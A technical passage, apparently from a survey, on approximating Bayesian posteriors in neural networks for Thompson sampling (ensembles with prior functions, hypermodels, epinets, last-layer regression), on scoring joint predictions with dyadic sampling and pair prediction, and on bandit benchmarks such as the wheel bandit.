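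They also warn that predicting with sampled networks can take up to a thousand times as much computation as predicting with a single network, because it averages over many samples. This hardly affects Thompson sampling, which uses one sample per decision. The agent's main difficulty is that its data keep changing, whereas these comparisons use fixed datasets. The comparisons are scored mainly by the log probability of each test point taken separately, so they measure marginal predictions.

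### Ensembles, and why their members agree

A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained from different random starting weights, and each network is one possible draw from the approximate posterior. To compute the joint probability of several outcomes, the ensemble multiplies each network's probabilities for those outcomes, then averages the products across networks. Practical ensembles often have ten networks or fewer.

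Sommer and Rügamer describe ensembles as a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases. But Izmailov and colleagues found that ensemble predictions were about as close to those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as Langevin sampling's were, and closer than those of variational inference. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* found that sampling around each member's trained weights, instead of using only those weights, generally didn't improve large enough ensembles on data resembling the training data.

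Exploration depends on what the ensemble members predict where there is no data, and they tend to agree there. Training usually starts from small weights, so every network's output is close to zero at first. The networks then see the same data and extrapolate from it in similar ways. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer show this with eleven points, with x running from −1 to 1. The target is 0 at the first ten points and 5 at the last. A plain ensemble fits the points exactly and has almost no spread, even far outside the data.

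Bootstrapping, which trains each member on a random resample of the data, only partly fixes this. About 35% of resamples leave out the last point, so the members disagree to the right of it. To the left, every target is zero, and resampling zeros gives only zeros, so the members agree however far left one goes. An agent that has received only zero reward therefore has no network that predicts a positive reward, and no reason to explore.

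### Prior functions

A prior function is a fixed random network added to a trained one. The procedure is as follows.

1. Create a network with small random weights for each member of the ensemble.
2. Give each member its own noisy or resampled copy of the data.
3. Draw a second random network for each member and never change it.
4. Train the first network so that the *sum* of the two fits the member's data.

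Suppose one ensemble member's fixed network outputs 0.4 at an input where the reward is 1. Training brings its trained network to 0.6 there, so the two sum to 1. Another member's fixed network might output −0.3, and its trained network learns 1.3. At an input far from the data, nothing trains these networks to offset the fixed ones, so the members keep disagreeing. If the agent goes there, training on the new data makes them agree.

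In linear models with normal noise, this procedure gives exact posterior draws. Suppose a single action's mean reward has a standard normal prior, and its rewards have noise of variance 1. After three rewards, each member adds fresh standard normal noise to each reward and draws one value from the prior. It estimates the mean as the sum of the three perturbed rewards and the prior draw, divided by 4. This estimate varies between members with variance 4/16, or 1/4, which is the posterior variance. Without the prior draw, the variance would be 3/16, and before any data it would be 0 instead of 1. Without the noise added to the rewards, it would be 1/16.

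In linear models, pulling each member's weights towards a random draw from the prior gives the same result as adding a fixed function, but in deep networks the added function worked much better. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer suggest that this is because a network has vastly more weights than outputs, so it makes sense to impose the prior on the outputs. With the added function, the starting weights also don't have to both express prior uncertainty and allow fast training. Dwaracherla and colleagues note that weights large enough to express real prior uncertainty make training too slow.

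If the prior function is too small, the agent stops exploring early, and if it is too large, the agent takes longer to overcome it. *The Neural Testbed* (2021), a benchmark of joint predictions, reports that prior functions were crucial to the improvement over plain ensembles. But its prior functions came from the same distribution as the process that generated the data, which is an advantage not available in real problems.

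### Hypermodels

A hypermodel computes a network's weights from the index z. In the linear version, the weights are a + Bz, where z is a vector of random normal numbers and training adjusts the vector a and matrix B. An ensemble is the special case in which z instead selects one column of B. Mean-field variational inference corresponds to a diagonal B, although it usually uses a different training loss.

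B would need a million columns, or 10^12 entries, to represent every dependence among a million weights. Dwaracherla and colleagues instead used an index z of 30 numbers for small networks. To train the hypermodel, they attached a fixed random vector to each data point and shifted its target by an amount that depends on that vector and z. Each index therefore has its own fixed noisy copy of the data, as each ensemble member does. The researchers used prior functions here too.

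In a bandit with independent actions, a hypermodel reached a target level of regret with 50 to 100 times less computation than an ensemble. The same paper proves that a linear hypermodel can represent essentially any distribution over functions on a finite set of inputs, but the construction uses one index number per input, so it doesn't show that a small index is enough. It is less clear why leaving out the noise on the targets lowered regret for both hypermodels and ensembles in the neural-network bandit. The paper suggests that the randomness of training supplied enough noise, and noise on the targets did help once the rewards were noisier.

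*Q-Star Meets Scalable Posterior Sampling* (2024) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. Each action has its own learned matrix and vector, and each of these has a fixed counterpart.

### Bayesian regression on the last layer

The last layer of most networks is linear, and the exact posterior of a linear model has a formula. Riquelme and colleagues train a network in the usual way, take the outputs of its last hidden layer as features, and run exact Bayesian linear regression on them. A draw from the posterior is one set of regression weights for each action. With 100 features, each action needs a covariance matrix of 10,000 numbers, compared with 10^12 for the covariance matrix of a whole network with a million weights.

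The agent can update the regression after every reward but train the network only occasionally. Variational methods and Langevin sampling instead learn the features and the uncertainty together, so their uncertainty can be wrong whenever the agent acts before training has finished. The drawback of the regression approach is that each round of training changes the features, so the agent has to recompute them for all past data.

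For any one action, the draws have the right dependence across inputs if the features are right. But the version Riquelme and colleagues tested regresses each action separately, so the draws for different actions are independent and (c) is missing. This version also ignores uncertainty about the features. If the network maps a new kind of input to familiar features, the regression treats that input as familiar too.

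### The epinet

An epinet is a small network that adds an epistemic index to a large one. Its output is added to that of the large network, called the base network:

f(x, z) = μ(x) + σ(sg[φ(x)], z), where σ = σ_L + σ_P.

Here μ(x) is the base network's output, and φ(x) is features from inside that network, usually its last hidden layer. The epinet σ has a learnable part, σ_L, and a fixed random part, σ_P, which is a prior function. The symbol sg, for "stop gradient", means that training treats the features as constants when it adjusts the epinet, so the epinet can't distort the features that the base network relies on. Osband and colleagues found that this made training more reliable.

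The learnable part starts with outputs close to zero, so at first the variation with z comes from the fixed part. The agent computes the base network once and the epinet once per index, so extra draws take very little computation. On the ImageNet image collection, Osband and colleagues froze a pretrained network and added an epinet with an index of 30 numbers and one hidden layer of 50 units. The combined model made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters in total than two networks.

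The training loss is the ordinary marginal log-loss, averaged over random indices, even though the purpose is better joint predictions. The loss scores each index separately, so the function for each index has to fit the data by itself, just as each ensemble member does. The joint prediction comes from the differences that remain between these functions. In the linear case, Osband and colleagues prove that training with suitable noise on the targets approaches the exact posterior as the dimension of the index grows. For deep networks, the evidence is experimental.

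An epinet that receives only last-layer features can't distinguish two inputs with the same features, and last-layer regression has the same weakness. For ImageNet, Osband and colleagues therefore gave the epinet's fixed part small random networks that take the image itself as input.

Epistemic networks are defined more broadly than distributions over weights, so the definition also covers the epinet. Any distribution over the base network's weights can be written in the form f(x, z), but an epinet can produce functions that the base network could not represent with any weights.

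### A new network for each draw

In *Thompson Sampling in Function Spaces via Neural Operators*, Oliveira, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a new network from random weights at every step and treat it as one draw of a whole function. They study problems that require computationally demanding physical simulations, such as finding the porous structure through which a liquid flows best. The agent trains the network on all results so far, picks the structure with the best predicted performance, and simulates it.

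A very wide network with random weights behaves like a draw from a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly normal. Oliveira and colleagues show that training the network, for example by changing only its last layer, turns this draw into an approximate draw from the posterior. Each step takes time proportional to the number of past results, t, while an exact Gaussian process takes time proportional to t³.

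The stated loss includes a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero, and it has a single minimum when only the last layer is trained. Training to convergence would therefore erase that layer's random starting values, and very wide networks would all end up nearly the same. The draws keep their spread only if the penalty is tiny, training stops early, or the penalty instead pulls the weights towards their starting values, as in the linear result for prior functions.

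Another recent approach, *PFN-TS* (Tan, Ng and colleagues, 2026), needs no training during the task. It uses a prior-data fitted network, which computes an approximate Bayesian prediction from a dataset in a single pass. The network predicts the next noisy reward, object (a), and sampling from that prediction would be the mistake that Mittal and colleagues analyzed. *PFN-TS* instead estimates the variance of the mean reward from predictions made with portions of the data whose lengths grow geometrically. If each portion is twice as long as the last, 10,000 observations require about 14 portions, whereas earlier methods of this type needed 10,000 portions.

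### What the methods cost

The table gives the sizes for a hypothetical network with a million weights, 100 last-layer features and ten actions. Each ensemble has 30 members and each index has 30 numbers.

| Method | Numbers to learn or update | Work for a new draw |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution over all weights, with every dependence | 1,000,000 million | Infeasible |
| Mean-field variational inference | 2 million | Add noise to every weight |
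| Dropout | 1 million | Switch off random units |
| Langevin sampling | 1 million | More training steps |
| Ensemble, with or without prior functions | 30 million | Pick one of 30 networks |
| Linear hypermodel | 31 million | Multiply a matrix by the index |
| Last-layer regression | 1.1 million | Draw 100 numbers per action |
| Epinet | 1.02 million | Run the small network |
| New network for each draw | 1 million | Train from scratch |

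Prior functions add fixed parameters that need storage but no training. The hypermodel has about as many trainable parameters as the ensemble, but it can produce any number of different draws, while the ensemble can produce only 30.

The choice of method also depends on how long each action takes. If each action is a simulation that runs for hours, training a network from scratch adds relatively little time. A website choosing an ad needs its posterior sample within milliseconds, so any lengthy training has to happen between decisions.

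## Measuring joint predictions

A researcher who ranks these methods by their joint predictions has to choose which inputs to predict together. That choice can hide the differences between methods or make them large.

### The Neural Testbed

*The Neural Testbed* generates its problems from random neural networks, so the researchers know the true probability of every label.

1. Draw a network with two hidden layers of 50 units and random weights.
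2. Draw training inputs, each consisting of two normally distributed numbers, and draw one of two labels for each input from the network's output probabilities.
3. Train a method on these examples.
4. Draw ten new inputs and their labels, and compare the probability the method gave to all ten labels together with their probability under the true network.

The average logarithm of the ratio in step 4 is the KL divergence of order 10. Repeating the step with one input gives the marginal score. The scores are averages over training sets of 1 to 1,000 examples and three levels of label noise. Because each method is compared with someone who knows the true network, even exact inference would score above zero, but this offset is the same for every method. The researchers tuned each method to minimize its marginal loss plus a tenth of its joint loss, which gives the two about equal weight.

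| Method | Accuracy | KL, one input | Ten times that | KL, ten inputs together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 79.3% | 0.129 | 1.29 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 79.2% | 0.128 | 1.28 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 79.3% | 0.128 | 1.28 | 1.347 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 79.2% | 0.129 | 1.29 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 79.3% | 0.130 | 1.30 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 79.0% | 0.129 | 1.29 | 1.015 |
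| Langevin sampling | 79.6% | 0.122 | 1.22 | 0.947 |

A single network's joint prediction is the product of its marginal predictions, so its joint loss should be exactly ten times its marginal loss. The reported joint loss is 6% higher, presumably because the two scores come from different random test samples. Plain ensembles, dropout and variational inference do no better than the single network, so their draws contain almost no useful information about how labels depend on each other. The last three methods do much better. Langevin sampling beats the ensemble with prior functions by 0.07 nats, but only because its marginal predictions are slightly better. It also needs orders of magnitude more computation.

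The ensemble with prior functions has the worst calibration error of the seven methods, 0.085 against 0.078 for the single network. Calibration error measures how far predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies, one label at a time. It is a common criterion for choosing a method, but here it would have led someone to reject the ensemble, which is one of the best at joint prediction.

Prior functions helped only with training sets of up to about 30 examples, and the gap between ensembles with and without them widened steadily as τ rose from 1 to 10. The gap probably overstates their benefit, since the testbed's prior functions match its true networks.

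Two later runs had similar results. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* repeated the comparison over ten random seeds, and most methods' marginal scores were statistically indistinguishable from a single network's, while their joint scores differed clearly. Osband and colleagues added the epinet, which made better joint predictions than the other methods they compared and used less computation.

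The researchers also checked whether the ranking depends on the network that generates the data. They kept the tuned methods and changed either the generator's activation function, the rule that turns a unit's input into its output, or the width of its hidden layers, trying seven activation functions and widths from 5 to 100 units. The methods' joint scores stayed highly correlated across generators. Their marginal scores were highly correlated only between similar generators and were sometimes negatively correlated, as one would expect if the tiny marginal differences are mostly noise. In all these checks, the data still came from random networks with two-dimensional inputs and two labels.

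### Why random inputs stop working

Ten random inputs with two features each lie fairly close together, so the label of one tells an agent something about the others. With many features, it tells the agent little. Suppose the labels depend on a weighted sum of the features, with weights the agent doesn't know. Before the agent sees any data, the correlation between the sums at two random inputs is typically around 0.7 with two features and 0.1 with a hundred. When the labels are almost independent, an agent loses almost nothing by treating them as independent.

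*Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a bag of coins. Each coin has its own rate of heads, and every rate is equally likely. An agent that treats every toss as an independent fair toss makes exact marginal predictions, but it can never learn which coins land heads more often. If the bag holds 1,000 coins and the test tosses ten coins picked at random, some coin is picked more than once in only 4.4% of tests. The agent's KL divergence from the exact prediction is then about 0.0025 nats, which is easy to miss.

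A test that tosses one coin ten times detects this agent but misses another that is just as bad. The second agent believes that all the coins share one unknown rate. Its predictions for repeated tosses of any single coin are exact, but every result changes its estimate for all the coins equally, so it never has a reason to prefer one.

The solution in the 2022 paper is dyadic sampling, which picks two inputs at random and then draws each of the ten test inputs from that pair. Both inputs appear in 99.8% of tests. The table gives the KL divergences for the two bad agents in the coin example, assuming the tosses in the dyadic test are split evenly.

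| Agent's belief | Ten random coins out of 1,000 | One coin, ten tosses | Two coins, five tosses each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every toss is fair and independent | 0.0025 | 1.08 | 0.74 |
| All coins share one unknown rate | 0.52 | 0 | 0.57 |

Only the dyadic test gives both agents a clearly bad score.

The same thing happens in logistic regression, where a weighted sum of the inputs determines the probability of a label. With five or more input dimensions, the scores of an agent with exact beliefs and one that always predicts 50% differed by less than a factor of two, even with 10,000 random test inputs. With dyadic sampling, ten test inputs were enough to produce a twofold difference.

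### What a dyadic score covers

In high dimensions, a dyadic score depends mostly on the per-action posterior (b) and hardly at all on dependence across inputs (c). In logistic regression with 100 dimensions and almost noise-free labels, an agent that always predicts 50% has a log-loss of 6.9 nats on ten labels, against about 1.4 for exact beliefs, which make the repeated labels predictable. An agent that is exactly right about each input but treats the two inputs as unrelated loses at most about 0.005 nats on average when their correlation is 0.1, a typical value. The score would therefore change noticeably if an agent assumed a false link between two unrelated inputs, but barely if it missed a weak link. The original two-dimensional testbed, whose ten inputs are all different, is a better test of (c).

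The 2022 paper describes dyadic sampling as a heuristic and notes that an agent could do well on it while making poor predictions for larger sets of inputs. Suppose that each of three actions either always or never gives a reward, that the number of rewarding actions is even, and that the four possible combinations are equally likely. Any two actions are independent, but two together determine the third. An agent that correctly predicts each action separately but treats all three as independent gets a perfect dyadic score. This can't happen in a Gaussian process, because the means and pairwise covariances determine the whole joint distribution.

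Researchers have adopted the method for practical systems. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) uses it to score networks that predict which answers people will prefer. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025) uses it with ten inputs per test to score methods for deciding which data to label.

### Results in high dimensions and on real data

With dyadic sampling, Osband and colleagues extended the testbed to 10 and 100 input dimensions, with up to 1,000 training examples per dimension. At 100 dimensions, ordinary joint scores were statistically indistinguishable from marginal ones, and prior functions appeared to make no difference. The dyadic scores differed widely between methods and ranked them in the same order as the ordinary joint scores did in two dimensions. Prior functions also helped over a wider range of training-set sizes as the number of dimensions grew.

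They then compared the seven methods on ten public datasets, including small tables of wine and credit data, handwritten digits and letters, and the CIFAR-10 photographs. They tuned every method separately for each dataset and used training sets of 10, 100 and 1,000 examples as well as the full set. No method had significantly better marginal predictions than a single network, but the dyadic scores differed greatly. Across methods, the average dyadic scores on the testbed and on the real data had a correlation of 0.94. The relationship held for the full training sets alone, and it was significant within every dataset except iris, which has only 120 training examples. This partly answers the worry about the testbed's prior functions, since nobody knows the process that generates photographs.

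Real datasets, however, have only one label per test input, so the dyadic test on real data repeats the same label each time it repeats an image. Suppose an agent gives "cat" a probability of 0.6, and the test shows the image five times, always with the label "cat". Like the trick-coin agent, an agent that treats all its uncertainty as epistemic gives five cats a probability of 0.6, while one that attributes the uncertainty to real disagreement among people gives them only 0.08. The first agent always scores higher, even when people do disagree about the image. A single network could get a very good score by drawing one label per image and repeating it. The 2022 paper defends the assumption of noise-free labels by pointing out that a plain network is highly accurate on these datasets. The synthetic testbed avoids this problem by drawing a fresh label for each repetition.

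### Scoring correlations alone

Wang, Sun and Grosse (2020), in *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty*, had already considered scoring joint predictions by their log-likelihood and rejected the idea. They scored random batches of five points in regression and found that a model's joint score depended almost entirely on its marginal score. They explained that differences in the marginal predictions outweighed everything else and that random points are usually too far apart to be correlated.

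They proposed to score only the correlations that a model predicts between the function's values at different inputs. On synthetic data, where they could compute the true correlations, they measured how closely the model's correlations tracked them and called this score the metacorrelation. For real data, they replaced each model's means and variances with those of a reference model, kept its correlations, and computed the joint log-likelihood on batches of strongly correlated points. Each model served as the reference in turn.

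Suppose the reference model predicts a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at each of two points, and both outcomes turn out to be 1. A model that predicts a correlation of 0.8 scores 0.96 nats higher than one that predicts no correlation. If the outcomes are 1 and −1 instead, the first model scores 3.5 nats lower than the second. The means and variances predicted by these two models do not affect their scores.

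Wang and colleagues compared these scores with performance on a task that depends on correlations, in which a model chooses which examples to label to improve its predictions at known test points. On synthetic data, performance had a correlation of 0.76 with the metacorrelation. When models instead chose the examples most informative about their own parameters, performance appeared unrelated to the quality of their variances.

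On eight real regression datasets, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had the best average rank, 1.8 on a scale from 0 (best) to 6 (worst), followed by plain ensembles at 1.9. Mean-field variational inference averaged 4.4 and dropout 4.7, although dropout's marginal likelihoods were good.

*The Neural Testbed* replies in one sentence that joint likelihoods can provide information beyond the marginals, and its evidence is the table of scores. Both findings can be true, because a joint score combines marginal accuracy with accuracy about dependence, and whichever varies more between methods determines the ranking. In the testbed, tuning made the marginal losses nearly equal. They differ by at most 0.008 nats per input, or 0.08 over ten inputs, while the joint losses differ by 0.43. Among models with very different marginal predictions, differences in dependence would be hard to see, as Wang and colleagues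 found. Their other reason was that random points are nearly uncorrelated, a problem that dyadic sampling later addressed.

The two approaches still disagree about plain ensembles, which rank near the top by correlations but do no better than a single network on the testbed. One possible explanation is that correlations don't measure how wide the draws are. An agent whose draws all have the correct correlations but only a third of the correct spread has a perfect metacorrelation. Draws that narrow kept the under-exploring agent of Phan and colleagues on the wrong action. A good score for Thompson sampling therefore has to include the spread, and correlations are most useful for diagnosing where a joint prediction goes wrong.

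### Pairs of answers to one question

Collecting several people's labels for the same image is a more direct way to test whether an agent can separate noise from ignorance. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) train a network to predict two people's answers to the same question, showing it the first answer before it predicts the second. Seeing the first answer should change the network's prediction of the second only if the network doesn't already know how often people give each answer.

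The size of the change gives an estimate of the network's ignorance:

variance = p(y) × (p(y again, after seeing y) − p(y)).

For the rabbit–duck drawing, suppose the network gives "duck" a probability of 0.5. If seeing one person answer "duck" leaves the probability at 0.5, the variance is zero. If the probability rises to 0.6, the variance is 0.05, so the true share of people who answer "duck" typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.22. If the probability rises to 1, the variance is 0.25, the largest possible.

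Johnson and colleagues prove that if the pair predictions are calibrated, this variance equals the squared error of the network's single-answer probabilities, averaged over inputs for which the network makes the same pair prediction. The result requires no prior over functions and covers errors that arise because the network is too simple for the data. An ensemble can miss such errors because all its members may give the same wrong answer.

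They tested this on CIFAR-10H, in which more than 50 people labeled each of 10,000 photographs. They also made a harder version with more random labels and scrambled pixels at the center of each image. The table compares the variance each method predicted with its actual squared error, both summed over the labels.

| Method | Predicted, standard | Actual, standard | Predicted, harder | Actual, harder |
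|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, assuming people never disagree | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
| Ensemble of 8 networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Network trained on pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |

The ensemble predicted the same variance in both versions, although its error nearly tripled. The epinet underestimated its error by a factor of almost five on the standard version. A pair-trained network with a different design, which tracks how far an input is from the training data, estimated its error to within 0.003 on both versions. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the epinet, because Johnson and colleagues tuned all the methods for likelihood and deliberately did not tune them for accurate variances, whereas the testbed tuned its methods partly for joint loss. The first row also shows that the assumption behind the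 dyadic test on real data can be badly wrong, since a network that treats all disagreement as its own ignorance overestimates its error by a factor of two to four.

Pair prediction is joint prediction of order 2 at a repeated input, so it tests only the mean and variance of (b). *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) generalizes the test to k answers per question. With k = 1 the test is ordinary calibration, and as k grows it approaches a test of the whole distribution of answer rates. With yes-or-no answers, the joint distribution of k answers determines the first k moments of the distribution of answer rates.

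These tests need repeated answers, which aren't available in some fields. A patient has only one health outcome, for example. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) extends pair prediction to regression and proves that, without assumptions about how the data arise, a model trained on a single outcome per input can estimate only the total uncertainty and can't separate its two sources. A bandit agent with a fixed set of actions can get another reward from any action by taking it again, but an agent that sees a new user at each step usually can't, because the same user rarely comes back in the same circumstances.

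### Tests that rank methods differently

*Can we trust our models?* (2026) proposes a test that needs only one label per input. The model outputs a distribution over the probability of a label. The test groups the inputs for which the model gives the same distribution, and checks that the label's frequency in each group matches the distribution's mean. This is stricter than ordinary calibration, because it separates predictions that have the same mean but different spreads. But it doesn't check whether the spread is correct. If a model predicts that each of a thousand fair coins always lands the same way, with even odds on heads or tails, about half of the observed tosses will be heads and the model will pass.

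In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) examined whether the usual tests favor the same methods. They compared fourteen methods on datasets with several human labels per image. Their main test was whether a method's uncertainty estimate identifies the inputs where its predictions are much worse than the best possible ones. They call this excess loss "regret", but it concerns a single prediction and is not the regret of a bandit agent. They also scored the methods on detecting images unlike the training data and on choosing which images to label next.

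On CIFAR-10H, the ranking by excess loss correlated at only 0.18 with the ranking by label choice, and at 0.18 or 0.04 with the ranking by detection, depending on how unusual the images were. Random variation can't explain these low correlations, because two runs of the excess-loss test with different seeds correlated at 0.93. On a suite of eight other image datasets, the median correlations were −0.06 for label choice and 0.21 for detection.

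Paplhám and colleagues gave the learner the true excess loss at every image, the best possible estimate of this kind, and let it request labels where that loss was highest. On the eight-dataset suite, this did about as well as choosing at random, or worse. Choosing by simple scores, such as how evenly a network spreads its probability over the labels, generally worked better. The researchers explain that the value of a label depends on how much it improves predictions at all the other inputs, which the excess loss at one input doesn't measure. To estimate that improvement, a learner would need to know the dependence across inputs, object (c), which none of the scores based on repeated answers to a single question measures.

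## Bandit experiments

Methods rank differently on different tests of predictive uncertainty, so several groups have run the methods inside Thompson sampling and measured the regret. Most of these experiments use contextual bandits, where the best action depends on information, called the context, that the agent sees before each choice.

### The Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown

Riquelme and colleagues built eight bandits from public datasets, including mushroom records, census answers and songs. An agent saw the rows one at a time, chose an action for each, and learned only that action's reward. All the neural networks had two hidden layers of 100 units and, by default, trained for 20 or 100 small batches after every 20 steps. Riquelme and colleagues repeated each experiment 50 times, shuffling the rows each time.

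An agent facing a new bandit usually can't be tuned on the same problem beforehand. The researchers therefore ran most algorithms in three versions, one with settings they guessed, one tuned on the mushroom data, and one tuned on the Statlog dataset. This made 53 entries, including an agent that chose at random. The table gives the mean rank of some entries across the datasets, where lower is better.

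| Agent | Mean rank, guessed settings | Mean rank, best of three versions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model with exact posterior | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| Last-layer regression | 22.0 | 17.4 |
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| Greedy network with some random actions | 23.6 | 23.2 |
| Greedy network | 28.7 | 28.7 |
| Dropout | 30.5 | 20.3 |
| Langevin-type sampling | 30.8 | 21.8 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 39.8 | 34.4 |

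Last-layer regression did better than the greedy network it was built on. It took roughly 1.4 to 2.4 times as long to run, while the ensemble of ten networks took about ten times as long. Riquelme and colleagues also found last-layer regression easy to tune, and recommended learning features separately from estimating uncertainty.

The exact linear posterior had the best average rank, even though it cannot represent nonlinear rewards. On Statlog it had 7.3% of the random agent's regret, against 0.9% for last-layer regression, but its accurate uncertainty made up for this on the other datasets. However, these datasets don't require much exploration. A linear model that acted greedily except for 1% random actions had a mean rank of 18.1, ahead of nearly every neural agent. In many cases the randomness of training alone made a network explore enough, so a benchmark like this can't separate good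 posterior samples from bad ones very well.

Variational inference may have done badly mainly because it was undertrained, rather than because of the kind of posterior it produces. To find the cause, Riquelme and colleagues applied it to a linear model, where a formula gives the exact mean-field solution. Gradient training improved with more passes through the data, but always had more regret than the formula. The amount of training affected regret far more than the difference between the mean-field solution and the exact posterior did. The agent's regret therefore reflects an incompletely fitted approximation, and a joint-prediction score measured after long training on a fixed dataset might not reveal this problem.

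### The wheel bandit

Riquelme and colleagues designed the wheel bandit to control how much exploration a problem needs. Each context is a random point in a circle of radius 1, and there are five actions. Action 1 is safe, with a mean reward of 1.2 everywhere. The other four usually have a mean reward of 1.0, but if the point lies farther than δ from the center, one of them, depending on the quadrant, has a mean reward of 50.

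The large reward is available in a fraction 1 − δ² of contexts, which is 75% for δ = 0.5 and 2% for δ = 0.99. An agent that tries a risky action a few times will probably see a reward of 1.0 and conclude that action 1 is better. The table gives regret as a percentage of the random agent's. The last row is calculated for an agent that always takes the safe action.

| Agent | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.99 |
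|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer regression | 1.1 | 4.3 | 11.4 | 52.6 |
| Linear model with exact posterior | 1.6 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 57.9 |
| Langevin-type sampling | 7.6 | 19.3 | 25.6 | 45.6 |
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 5.9 | 90.6 | 102.6 | 101.8 |
| Greedy network | 25.1 | 89.9 | 104.7 | 104.2 |
| Dropout | 43.8 | 101.1 | 108.2 | 104.3 |
| Always the safe action | 124 | 122 | 120 | 104 |

At δ = 0.99, the greedy network, dropout and the ensemble do about as badly as an agent that never tries a risky action. Riquelme and colleagues suggest that the ensemble's networks mostly agreed because the large reward was so rare. The ensemble had no prior functions to make its networks disagree.

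The ensemble and last-layer regression have nearly the same mean rank on the real datasets, 22.4 and 22.0, but on the wheel bandit at δ = 0.9 the ensemble has twenty times as much regret. The wheel is therefore better evidence than the real datasets that posterior quality matters, although Riquelme and colleagues did not score any agent's joint predictions.

### Data collected under a poor posterior

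A bandit agent with a poor posterior also collects poor data for updating it. Riquelme and colleagues illustrate this with six actions whose rewards depend linearly on 20 features. After 500 steps, two runs of Thompson sampling with exact posteriors had similar beliefs, except about actions that are rarely the best, for which they had little data. A run with an approximate posterior had clearly different beliefs. Most of the disagreement went away when Riquelme and colleagues computed the same approximation from the exact agent's data. Phan and colleagues later found the same effect in regret with their 50-action bandit.

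The feedback also makes a snapshot of an agent's accuracy misleading. Suppose an agent gets stuck on a bad action and tries it thousands of times. Its approximate posterior becomes accurate for that action, and both the approximate and exact posteriors stay near the prior for the other actions. The divergence between the two posteriors can then be small, even though the agent has lost a lot of reward. Riquelme and colleagues would prefer to compare the agent's posterior with the one exact Thompson sampling would have reached, but that comparison is hard to define because the two agents have seen different data.

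### Dropping the correlations between weights

Linear models allow a controlled test because their exact posterior is available and can be altered in a known way. Riquelme and colleagues compared the exact posterior with two approximations that treat the weights as independent. Diag keeps each weight's correct variance, and PrecisionDiag is the exact solution of mean-field variational inference.

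Suppose an action's mean reward depends on two weights, each with a posterior variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. In the context (1, −1), the mean reward is the first weight minus the second. Its variance is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2, because an error in one weight mostly cancels an error in the other. Diag omits the correlation and gives 1 + 1 = 2. PrecisionDiag gives each weight the variance it would have if the agent knew the other one, which is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, for a total of 0.38.

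| Variance of the drawn mean reward | Context (1, −1) | Context (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| Diag | 2 | 2 |
| PrecisionDiag | 0.38 | 0.38 |

A posterior like this arises when the agent has tried the action mostly in contexts close to (1, −1), so it knows the difference between the weights well but not their sum. If future contexts resemble past ones, those close to (1, −1) will be the most common. At (1, −1), Diag's variance is ten times too large, while PrecisionDiag's is less than twice too large. PrecisionDiag's severe error, a variance ten times too small, occurs in a kind of context that the agent will rarely meet.

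More features make Diag worse. In an extreme case, all d features always equal 1, each weight has a prior variance of 1, and the agent has seen 100 rewards with noise variance 1. The exact posterior for the mean reward then has a standard deviation of 0.10 for any d, while Diag's is 3.7 for 15 features and 5.4 for 30. After 10,000 rewards, Diag's is still 3.7 for 15 features, so the agent would keep choosing almost at random. PrecisionDiag's standard deviation for 15 features is also too large, but it shrinks from 0.39 after 100 rewards to 0.04 after 10,000.

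In the simulation with 20 actions, Diag's regret also became very high when the number of features rose from 15 to 30. On the real datasets, PrecisionDiag and the exact posterior performed almost equally.

| Linear agent | Mean rank, noise level learned | Mean rank, noise level assumed | Regret on Mushroom, % of random | Regret on Covertype, % of random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 13.9 | 16.4 | 2.4 | 34.0 |
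| Diag | 33.1 | 30.6 | 86.8 | 73.8 |
| PrecisionDiag | 14.3 | 15.8 | 3.5 | 34.0 |

The regret columns are for the versions that learn the noise level. On the wheel, which has only two features and contexts spread evenly in all directions, Diag's regret was close to the exact posterior's (53.6 against 57.9 at δ = 0.99). This fits the explanation, since the weights there are only weakly correlated.

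Tuning cut Diag's regret on the mushroom data from 86.8% to about 2.4%. Both tuned versions had a prior variance about 160 times smaller than the original, which limits how much excess variance Diag can add. The improvement didn't carry over to the rest of the suite, where the tuned versions still had mean ranks of about 28.

Ranking approximations by their KL divergence from the exact posterior favors Diag over PrecisionDiag, despite Diag's terrible regret. Diag has the smallest divergence of all approximations with independent weights when the true distribution comes first, which is the direction Wen and colleagues use. In the two-weight case, its divergence is 0.83 nats, against 3.4 for PrecisionDiag.

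Joint predictions rank Diag and PrecisionDiag correctly if the test uses the contexts the agent meets. For a long run of rewards in the context (1, −1), the divergence of the joint prediction approaches 0.70 nats for Diag and 0.08 for PrecisionDiag. For the context (1, 1), it approaches 0.13 for Diag and 3.3 for PrecisionDiag. A test that weighted both contexts equally would favor Diag.

The linear test also doesn't show that an agent needs the dependence between actions. Every agent in it fits a separate regression for each action, so draws for different actions are independent even in the exact version. At each step, the agent compares actions in a single context and needs only the posterior over each action's mean reward in that context, which is object (b). Dropping correlations between *weights* hurt performance because it gave that posterior the wrong width.

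### Neural bandits with a thousand actions

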